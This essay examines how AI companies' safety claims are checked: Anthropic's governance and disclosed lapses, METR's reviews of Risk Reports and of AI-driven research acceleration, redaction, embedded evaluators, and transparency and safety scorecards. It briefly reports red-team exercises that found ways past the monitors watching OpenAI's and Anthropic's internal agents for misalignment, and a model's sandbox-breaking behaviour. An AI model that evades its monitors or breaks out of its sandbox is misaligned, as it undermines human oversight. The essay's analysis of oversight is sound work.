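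The Trust's independence will matter more once Anthropic has sold shares to the public, as it was preparing to do in November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes a structure in which the Trust would elect a majority of the board, while Amodei and his six co-founders would control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He thinks the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The power to choose directors matters a great deal in a crisis but is little use for disputing one rating in a long technical report.

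Employees may be the best check, because they know what happened. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches and protecting the people who report them. The update added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is useful because many breaches of a scaling policy this intricate will look like ambiguities at first. An engineer who notices that a test ran with the wrong settings may not know whether the scaling policy forbids it.

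At least 200 employees must also see the unredacted Risk Report, so plenty of informed people would read any false statement in it. However, they have reasons to keep quiet, since many presumably own part of a company that, according to Observer, would be worth about $1.02 trillion at the top of its proposed price range.

An outside reviewer checks Anthropic's procedures about once a year. The reviewer can establish that a report came out on time and that the right people approved it, but not that its conclusions are correct.

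### The lapses Anthropic has disclosed

Much of what the public knows about breaches comes from Anthropic itself. Its October 2024 review listed four lapses, including tests that finished three days late and weak elicitation. Anthropic said the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush.

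The weak elicitation was worse than the delay because it could only make a model look safer than it was. Anthropic had noted the problem in an internal report and thought it probably hadn't seriously underestimated the model's capabilities.

Anthropic had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with others it considered better, without amending the policy, which was unclear about whether this change required an amendment. The remaining lapse concerned the safety buffer.

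After failing to follow several of its own rules, Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. Its call for flexibility is a little awkward given those failures, but the late tests support it, because a fixed deadline had left the company to choose between testing late and testing badly.

A more serious lapse, disclosed in August 2026, involved Anthropic's classifiers. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in them that the company had not noticed earlier. The disclosure led Anthropic to revise its earlier, more favourable assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Protection against these weapons is one of the few safeguards that Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its rivals do. During those eleven months, anyone who read in a system card that the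 safeguards were in place was relying on a weaker defence than Anthropic believed it had.

The gap presumably overlapped with the February Risk Report, but outside review of that report was unlikely to find it. METR reviewed the section on automated research, so it had no reason to test a filter that was part of a different argument.

### How Risk Reports work

A Risk Report brings together evidence that would otherwise be spread over many system cards, and covers some models that have no card at all. Anthropic considers a few ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, including misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It rates each risk in words, such as "very low" or "low", and explains the rating. Mowshowitz likes that the August edition covers both absolute and marginal risk. He finds it odd that cyberattacks aren't among the main threats, and complains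 that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objection but leaves its conclusion unchanged.

Anthropic published the August edition on the 14th. Its 186 pages cover February to July. The company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

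The policy's requirement for external review of a Risk Report depends on whether the model is "highly capable", meaning past the threshold for automated AI research, and whether the report is "significantly redacted". Anthropic had not found any of its models to be highly capable, so METR's reviews up to November 2026 were voluntary.

Those voluntary reviews were still fairly thorough. For a pilot in October 2025, METR (2025) received an unredacted report on sabotage risk and a draft critique of it by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also saw the internal evidence behind the company's conclusion that Claude Opus 4 had not reached a higher autonomy threshold. The draft critique is particularly useful because outside reviewers can start from the doubts of people who already know the system well.

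METR again saw the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but it asked for more analysis in places. The review also discussed the redactions planned for the public version.

The next review was much less favourable. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. This does not imply that the risk was high, since a poorly supported claim can still be true. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated version, which anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report.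 METR had no power to block anything, but its review apparently led Anthropic to rewrite part of its safety argument.

### Had Anthropic crossed its research threshold?

The threshold for automated research is met if AI helps double the overall rate of progress, or if models could replace Anthropic's researchers. According to a summary on the investment site Webull, Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code the company merged and made its research significantly faster. Anthropic did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. It rated the risk as low but was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests could no longer register improvements.

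Anthropic had invited METR to look into the claim, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts. METR worked on this assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its list of what Anthropic provided, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- data on algorithms and training compute;
- staff numbers, and which employees had contributed to which advances;
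- internal surveys, code output and spending on AI agents;
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic considered information too sensitive to hand over. METR nevertheless called the access unprecedented. It published its main findings on 5 November.

| Question | METR's finding | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About 2x | METR would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x |
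| How fast have scores on Anthropic's capability index risen since October 2025, compared with before? | 1.9x | 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x |
| How much of the current speed-up is due to AI? | About 80% | Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning |
| How much more productive do staff feel with the best internal model? | About 12x | Informal polls and interviews, which are hard to interpret |
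| Will shortages of compute, data or ideas stop further progress within a year? | METR saw no significant obstacle | METR changed its view several times during the work |

The capability index combines scores from many benchmarks and is Anthropic's version of one kept by the research group Epoch AI. Its confidence interval includes a doubling in the speed of progress, but also speeds well below that. Benchmarks favour tasks with answers that are easy to mark, so progress on vaguer work could be slower. METR says the speedup may be overestimated for this reason, or because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow. It may also be underestimated, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index had sometimes understated the models' real-world effects.

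The gap between the 12x and 2x figures has at least two possible explanations. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the 12x figure came from staff themselves, and that it was double what they reported when using Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them. Even if they don't, a researcher who writes code twelve times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to run.

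METR's estimates also don't directly show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. METR compared Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, whereas Anthropic also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would have expected without significant help from AI. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, and progress is now only about 1.7 times as fast as that (2 ÷ 1.2). At the top of METR's range, with a pace of 3 and the same 80% share, the ratio would be about 2.1 (3 ÷ 1.4). This calculation crudely assumes that one can simply subtract AI's contribution, but it shows how two people could accept METR's central estimates and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

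After reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. This was her personal reading, though an informed one.

On the same day, METR published a separate review of Anthropic's account of automated research in its August Risk Report. After comparing the public report with a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This seems to me the most damaging finding of the episode for Anthropic's disclosure system.

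A company can have good reasons to leave details out of a public report, but here the omissions and wording made the main issue seem less serious than it was.

Compliance was hard to check partly because the fastest progress was in models nobody outside the company could use. METR described three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. In September, Anthropic published two system cards that rated the released models as posing little risk from automated research. Those ratings could be accurate for each model without reflecting how quickly the company as a whole was progressing.

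### From "may soon" to "met"

Anthropic had begun to change its public position a few days earlier in its share prospectus, which it filed publicly on 26 October and amended on 2 November, four days after METR finished its work. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (Yang 杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the amendment that it might soon reach the threshold at which AI significantly accelerates research and development, based on internal estimates and what it expected of future models. It had not determined that any current model crossed the threshold and was still evaluating the data.

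It is unclear why this text appeared when it did. METR's findings are one possible reason. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that companies often revise a prospectus in response to questions from the US securities regulator, though not every change has that cause. Investors learned of the company's changed expectations before it issued any new Risk Report.

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the system card, the company still did not treat the threshold for Autonomy Threat Model 2, which concerns automated research, as crossed. Mowshowitz disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

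There is less evidence that Anthropic formally found it had met the threshold than there is for METR's estimates. Anthropic amended the prospectus again on 10 November, when it set a price range for the shares. Zinner reports that the company said in November that it had met the threshold, on the basis of expected models. If so, it went further than it had on 2 November. But a statement that Anthropic expected to meet the threshold soon is easy to confuse with one that it already met the threshold because of the models it expected. Anthropic could settle the matter in a forthcoming report on where it stood against its policy. In a 5 November statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the report in the following weeks.

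### What a finding would require

Anthropic's plans for automated research and its conditional duties to delay would apply after a finding. Rodriguez notes that the company meant to have its main measures against theft and its monitoring of AI development ready by this point, but its broad security programme isn't due until about eight months after the reported finding.

Whether a finding of dramatic acceleration would make external review of the next Risk Report compulsory is less clear. The rule applies to highly capable models, whereas dramatic acceleration describes a company. Read literally, the policy might allow Anthropic to say that it had met the threshold because of models it expected to build, that no existing model was highly capable, and that external review was therefore not required.

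A better reading is that the models causing the acceleration count as highly capable. The threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and a review that had to wait until one model could replace every researcher would come very late. But Anthropic interprets its own policy, and no outsider can overrule its interpretation. The Trust could avoid the argument by requesting a review, which it may do whether or not any model is highly capable.

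Anthropic adopted voluntary measures in November and, according to Yang, is also considering a policy change to preserve human control. Yang reports that the company has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

### Redaction and embedded evaluators

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. The conclusions did depend on it, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

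McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what was causing the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would also give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. The safety argument is serious, because if one technique accounts for much of the acceleration, publishing it could speed up every competitor. But the safety and commercial reasons would justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one was behind any particular decision.

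A company could let a second group examine the same unredacted evidence METR saw, or show the full report to a government body. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for it. Either option would test METR's judgement without the company having to publish details that competitors could copy.

Redaction mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from misaligned agents inside their companies. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of them had redacted further information that was important to its conclusions. The study probably involved fewer trade secrets than an inquiry into why one company's research is speeding up.

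In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators to give outsiders a more permanent view. Anthropic announced the first team on 15 October, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the terms. McCandlish says the assessment published in November is separate from this arrangement and began well before it.

| | Assessment published on 5 November | Embedded team |
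|---|---|---|
| Access | Data that Anthropic supplied over 11 weeks, and about 15 interviews | Six METR employees with office space, company hardware and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Publication | Overall conclusions freely, but evidence only after redaction | Independent assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices, without prior approval |
| What Anthropic may redact | Any non-public information | Limited areas, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture |

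The narrower right to redact is a large improvement on paper, but its value will depend on cases like the November one. Figures on algorithmic efficiency aren't customer data or legal advice, though they may count as details of architecture. If Anthropic can still remove them, the embedded team will know more than earlier reviewers but may not be able to tell the public much more.

### How independent the reviewers are

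KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need any one company's money, but it does need companies' cooperation. Anthropic decides which reviewers to invite, and a reviewer who embarrasses a company may not be invited back.

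METR's record is reassuring on this point, since it published unfavourable conclusions about Anthropic's reports in May and November and was still given wider access between the two. Its central role is more of a concern, because METR helped to invent scaling policies, tests new models, reviews Risk Reports and now supplies the embedded team. If its staff share a blind spot, the same mistake could pass through several apparently separate checks. Other groups do some of this work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design, like METR, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release.

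Reviewers with deep access also become targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. These incidents give companies a fair reason to keep evaluators on company hardware, where they can see secrets without taking copies.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

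OpenAI's main internal check, the Safety Advisory Group, consists of OpenAI leaders, so the separation between reviewer and decision-maker is slight.

OpenAI has let outsiders attack one of its safeguards. In a project that METR published in October 2026, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misaligned behaviour. They found new vulnerabilities. Earlier that year, a METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic and found several there. Such tests provide better evidence than a review of documents, because they show whether a safeguard works when someone tries to defeat it.

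There is less public evidence about Google DeepMind. Google took part in the four-company pilot, but METR's list of its publications includes no separate review of Google's safety case or monitoring. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. That support requires much less of a company than giving outsiders desks and access to its internal systems.

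### Reviewing compliance itself

In its reviews, METR mostly assesses whether a risk is as low as a company claims. A third-party compliance reviewer would instead check whether the company did what its policy requires. Apart from audits that laws have begun to require, the closest Anthropic has to such a review is the yearly check of its procedures.

A fuller review could use internal records to check compliance with each clause of the policy. The reviewer could confirm that testers used the elicitation methods they described, that 200 employees saw the unredacted Risk Report, and that the public version disclosed its redactions. Much of the result could be public, because reporting a missed deadline reveals no research secrets. Such a finding would also be easier to act on than a dispute over whether progress is 1.7 or 2 times as fast.

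Such a review can be only as demanding as the policy it checks. A company with lax rules could pass easily while a company with stricter rules failed on a technicality. And where the policy requires "a strong argument", the reviewer can't assess compliance without also judging the argument, which again requires technical experts and confidential evidence.

A review limited to paperwork would also miss failures that the company doesn't know about. For the eleven-month classifier gap, the records might well have shown that the safeguards were on and that the right people had approved them. To find the gap, someone would have had to send the classifiers dangerous requests and see what got through.

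## Transparency indices and safety scorecards

METR's evaluators can now work inside Anthropic, but most people who want to compare AI companies have only rankings compiled from public documents. The best-known ranking of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in 2023. Other scorecards grade the companies' safety policies or how well the companies seem to carry them out. Most of these rankings and scorecards do not measure how safe a company is, although it is easy to read them that way.

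### How the transparency index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that people adapt to many uses, such as the models behind Claude and ChatGPT. The index has 100 indicators, each a question about a developer or its main model, and awards one point for each adequate disclosure, whatever the answer. A company that discloses using a lot of energy in training gets the same point as one that discloses using very little.

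*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) sorts the current indicators into three groups: 34 on what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and the effects of that use. Few of them cover the dangers that scaling policies address. Five cover tests for risks, five cover mitigations, and one covers whether the company discloses its risk thresholds. By comparison, twelve cover how the company acquired its training data.

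For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to each write a report answering all 100 questions, and seven agreed. It compiled reports on six others from their websites, papers and model cards, with the help of an AI agent that searched the same sources. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, a slight conflict of interest because Anthropic was one of the six, but people checked everything it found.

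Two team members then scored each company on each indicator independently. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the remaining cases by discussion. The team sent each company its scores and invited a reply. Companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
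|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | A new 100, of which 9 are unchanged |
| Source of the evidence | The team's own search | Reports by the companies | Seven reports by companies, six by the team |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Wan and colleagues round the last average down to 40, while the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds it up to 41. There appears to be no 2026 edition yet. Wan and colleagues' 2026 journal paper describes the December 2025 edition.

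IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. The next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses. xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each, just above the record low of 12 that Amazon received in 2023. Most of the large frontier developers scored in the middle overall, but their scores varied widely between areas. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model.

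No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities. Without that information, readers of system cards can't tell how much of a good result reflects ability rather than answers the model had already seen.

### Why the fall from 58 to 40 is not like for like

Stanford announced the 2025 results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average score fell by 17 points, but the questions, the companies and the method of gathering evidence also changed.

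Of the 100 indicators in the new edition, 55 are new and 36 are modified, merged or split versions of old ones. Many are stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. To show that outsiders could reproduce a test, it must publish the code and prompts. Other changes made points easier to get. Companies need to name only their five largest data sources of each type, and a company that lacks some information, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, can earn the point by saying so and naming who has it. The stricter changes probably outweigh the easier ones, but the averages don't show by how much.

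The effect of the change in companies is easier to estimate. Four of the thirteen companies in 2025 were new to the index: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall would have been roughly half as large. The remaining nine-point fall still doesn't compare the same set of companies, because five of the fourteen from 2024 had dropped out.

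The nine companies scored in both years are more informative.

| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | Large rises | The companies |
| Amazon | −2 | The company |
| Anthropic | −5 | The index team |
| Google | −6 | The company |
| AI21 Labs | A fall of less than 10 | The company |
| OpenAI | −14 | The company |
| Meta | −29 | The company |
| Mistral | −37 | The index team |

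All nine companies faced the same new questions, so a harder list can't easily explain why Meta lost 29 points and Amazon only 2. The new questions may have suited some companies better than others, and each company was also scored on a newer model. But Meta and OpenAI both wrote their own reports and could correct their scores, so they probably had become less open than their rivals. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because it submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

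Six companies appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their ranks are more reliable than their scores for comparing years, since a harder list of criteria affects every company in the same year. Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two of the six in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. AI21 Labs, whose score rose from 25 to 66, is now first, and Anthropic is second, though it did not submit a report.

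The clearest evidence of decline, independent of the scoring, is that AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training and how much carbon this emitted. It disclosed all three in 2024 and none in 2025, even though its score had improved greatly since 2023.

### Whether the index changes what companies disclose

The best evidence that the index affects disclosure comes from 2024, when the team first asked companies to write their own reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as six months earlier, so different questions can't explain the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. Companies published new information relevant to an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company scored in both years published some. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models.

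The rise could also have come from easier data collection. In 2023 the team had to find all the information itself, whereas a company that writes its own report can point to pages that a searcher would miss. In the 2025 edition, both the human team and the AI agent missed information about the six companies that didn't write reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had overlooked on 13 indicators per company, and the team found information that the agent had missed on 8. Not all of this information would have earned a point, but the gaps suggest that the 2023 scores were somewhat too low.

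New information still seems to account for most of the rise. If each of the 16.6 indicators had earned a company one point, the 2024 average without the new information would have been about 41 (58 − 16.6), close to the 2023 average. This is a rough upper estimate of the effect, because some of the new information may not have earned points and the two editions covered different companies.

The index very probably caused these disclosures, since companies made them in reports requested for the index. But some were easy to make. Several companies, for instance, earned points by clarifying that they didn't use human labour to create training data, which is useful to know but much easier to disclose than poor pay or bad working conditions.

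The effect also proved fragile. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted submitted reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. A company can lose points by not submitting a report, but this apparently doesn't worry most of them much. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to enterprises, and a third said its team was too busy.

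Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little incentive to be exceptionally open. If so, the index may prevent the worst secrecy without encouraging much more than average disclosure. However, these five companies are close competitors with similar secrets, and might have had similar scores even if nobody had ranked them.

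IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could do so without greater harm to its business. Anyone can download IBM's model, and IBM's business customers may want detailed documentation. A frontier developer probably has more to lose if a competitor learns how it trained its best model.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

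The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) aims to assess safety as well as openness. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied.

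Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew best. They graded against absolute standards, with no fixed weights for the indicators in a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades, so the four indicators on existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI) together count as much toward the overall grade as the ten on information sharing. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

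| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | D |
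| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting alternative in place.

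Small changes in grade on this index mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+. One slightly harsher reviewer could have made that difference. Between the two editions, the panel also gained a new member and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. xAI fell from D to F in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, so part of its drop may reflect missing information.

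Expert judgement lets reviewers consider things a checklist would miss, but it can make grades hard to explain. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, and the institute attributes all three ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment. Yet in the frameworks domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while DeepSeek received an F. There may be a good reason for the difference, but readers can't tell what it is from the grades.

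### Grading promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve companies' scaling policies. The study comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management. It applies 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The criteria come largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

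For each criterion, a company scores between 0% (its policy doesn't mention the criterion) and 100% (its policy meets the highest possible standard). A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than one that it "may consider" doing it. The study gives quotations and reasons for each of its 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can find the passage in dispute. The transparency index also justifies each score, while the Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but not individual reviewers' grades.

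| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% |
| NVIDIA, xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

A policy that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would score 51%. The largest gap between typical and best practice is in governance, where the median score is 20% and the combined policy would score 75%. Only Anthropic documents a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, even the combined policy would score only 28%, which suggests that companies don't yet know how to do it well, or at least haven't written down how.

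These scores shouldn't be read like school exam marks, because the criteria, which the study calls aspirational, describe what people might expect of a nuclear plant operator. The study also discloses a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

SaferAI's 2025 company ratings are almost identical, with Anthropic at 35% and OpenAI at 33%, and no company rated above "weak". The same organisation produced these ratings and the study, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The Future of Life Institute's assessment isn't fully independent of SaferAI either, because its frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though different people assign the grades.

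The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The old version's promise to pause presumably helped its score, and the new version's more softly worded public goals might score lower. But the new reports and review procedures could earn points on other criteria.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models, protect the weights and report on risks. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the sixteen companies had kept these commitments. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the paper, also work on the transparency index, which uses a similar method.

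The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched for documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point for each indicator if they found enough evidence that it had met it. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places with at least 60% each.

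The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These scores reflect disclosure more than security, because a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any. A company may also have good reasons not to describe how it detects a disloyal employee. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the commitment barely applied to them.

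Even a high score doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour, because the company could earn points for work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months on what they did to fulfil each commitment, and how this differed from what they might otherwise have done. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate the difference, but outsiders would at least have a specific claim to examine.

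### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

The table below compares the two companies. It includes AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that gives most weight to risk assessment and to preventing models from scheming against their developers.

| Scorecard | What it mainly measures | Evidence from | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index | Disclosure | 2025 | Second of the six companies scored every year | Fifth or sixth of the same six |
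| Stelling and colleagues | Promised practice | 2025 | 34% | 33% |
| Wang and colleagues | Practice that companies report | To the end of 2024 | At least 60% | 83% |
| AI Lab Watch | Practice, as far as outsiders can tell | To July 2025 | 27% | 17% |
| Future of Life Institute | A mixture of all these | To June 2026 | C+ | C |

Anthropic leads on disclosure by a clear margin. On the transparency index, it discloses everything OpenAI does except details of a bug bounty programme and a data retention and deletion policy.

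OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises are about equally strong. Their scores differ by one percentage point, which is not meaningful when scorers have to choose between levels such as 25% and 50%. OpenAI scores higher on identifying and analysing risks, and Anthropic scores higher on treating them and on governance.

OpenAI's lead on the White House commitments is probably due partly to its products. Four of the 30 indicators concern ways to mark or recognise AI-generated images and audio. OpenAI sells tools that generate both, while Anthropic's models mainly produce text, so OpenAI had more opportunity to earn these points. Wang and colleagues themselves criticise the use of the same commitments for companies with different businesses.

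Meta and Google DeepMind rank differently depending on whether a scorecard grades only their written policies or also their safety work. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, by 21% to 20%, because its policy describes more concrete threat scenarios and makes firmer commitments to monitor models after release. Google's contains more phrases like "if deemed necessary". On AI Lab Watch, which also credits safety research and the tests a company has actually run, Google DeepMind leads by 21% to 5%. Stelling and colleagues' scores are more useful for comparing what companies have bound themselves to do, and AI Lab Watch's for comparing how much safety work they do.

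None of these scorecards relies much on outsiders' direct observations of company practice. The main exception is the Future of Life Institute's domain on current harms, where Anthropic received a B- and OpenAI a C. It includes results from safety benchmarks such as Stanford's HELM Safety, which outside researchers can run on a finished model. But these benchmarks can't show whether a thief could steal the weights or whether an agent misbehaves inside the company. The institute says it cannot assess how well companies protect their weights, because they rarely disclose this, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

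### Raising a score without becoming safer

The usual objection to scorecards is that a company can improve its score without reducing any risk. On the transparency index, for example, nine indicators concern computing power and the energy, carbon and water involved in training a model. A company could gain nine points by publishing these figures without changing how dangerous its model is.

Companies can use the same tactic with their policies. Suppose a company has the median score in all four areas of the framework study, or about 18% overall. If it copied the best governance provisions of its peers, its governance score would rise from 20% to 75% and its overall score to about 32%, just behind OpenAI. It could do this without improving a filter or running a test. Appointing the risk officer and auditors it had promised might well make the company safer, but wouldn't change its score.

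The Future of Life Institute lists improvements that companies could make to their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some would be substantial, such as removing OpenAI leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. But one of the institute's 37 indicators records only whether a company completed the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could endorse that statement, or refuse to, for reasons that have little to do with how it tests its models.

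Wan and colleagues rewrote indicators that companies could satisfy with useless statements, which makes empty disclosure harder. They claim to measure only transparency, so a high score for an open but unsafe company isn't a flaw in their index. It becomes a problem when a customer or journalist treats the score as a safety rating.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could earn points for setting thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who lack the necessary expertise. They also acknowledge that public grading may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released Grok 4 without the model card its policy implied. They argue that independent audits and legal penalties could bring practice closer to what companies promise. This is sensible, but it means that their scores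 alone can't establish that a company manages risk well.

A stronger defence is that even cynical improvements can be useful. A company that replaces "may consider" with "will" gives critics a commitment to hold it to and staff an argument to use in meetings. Publishing a test similarly lets outsiders find mistakes in it. But no scorecard measures how often critics, staff or outsiders use these opportunities.

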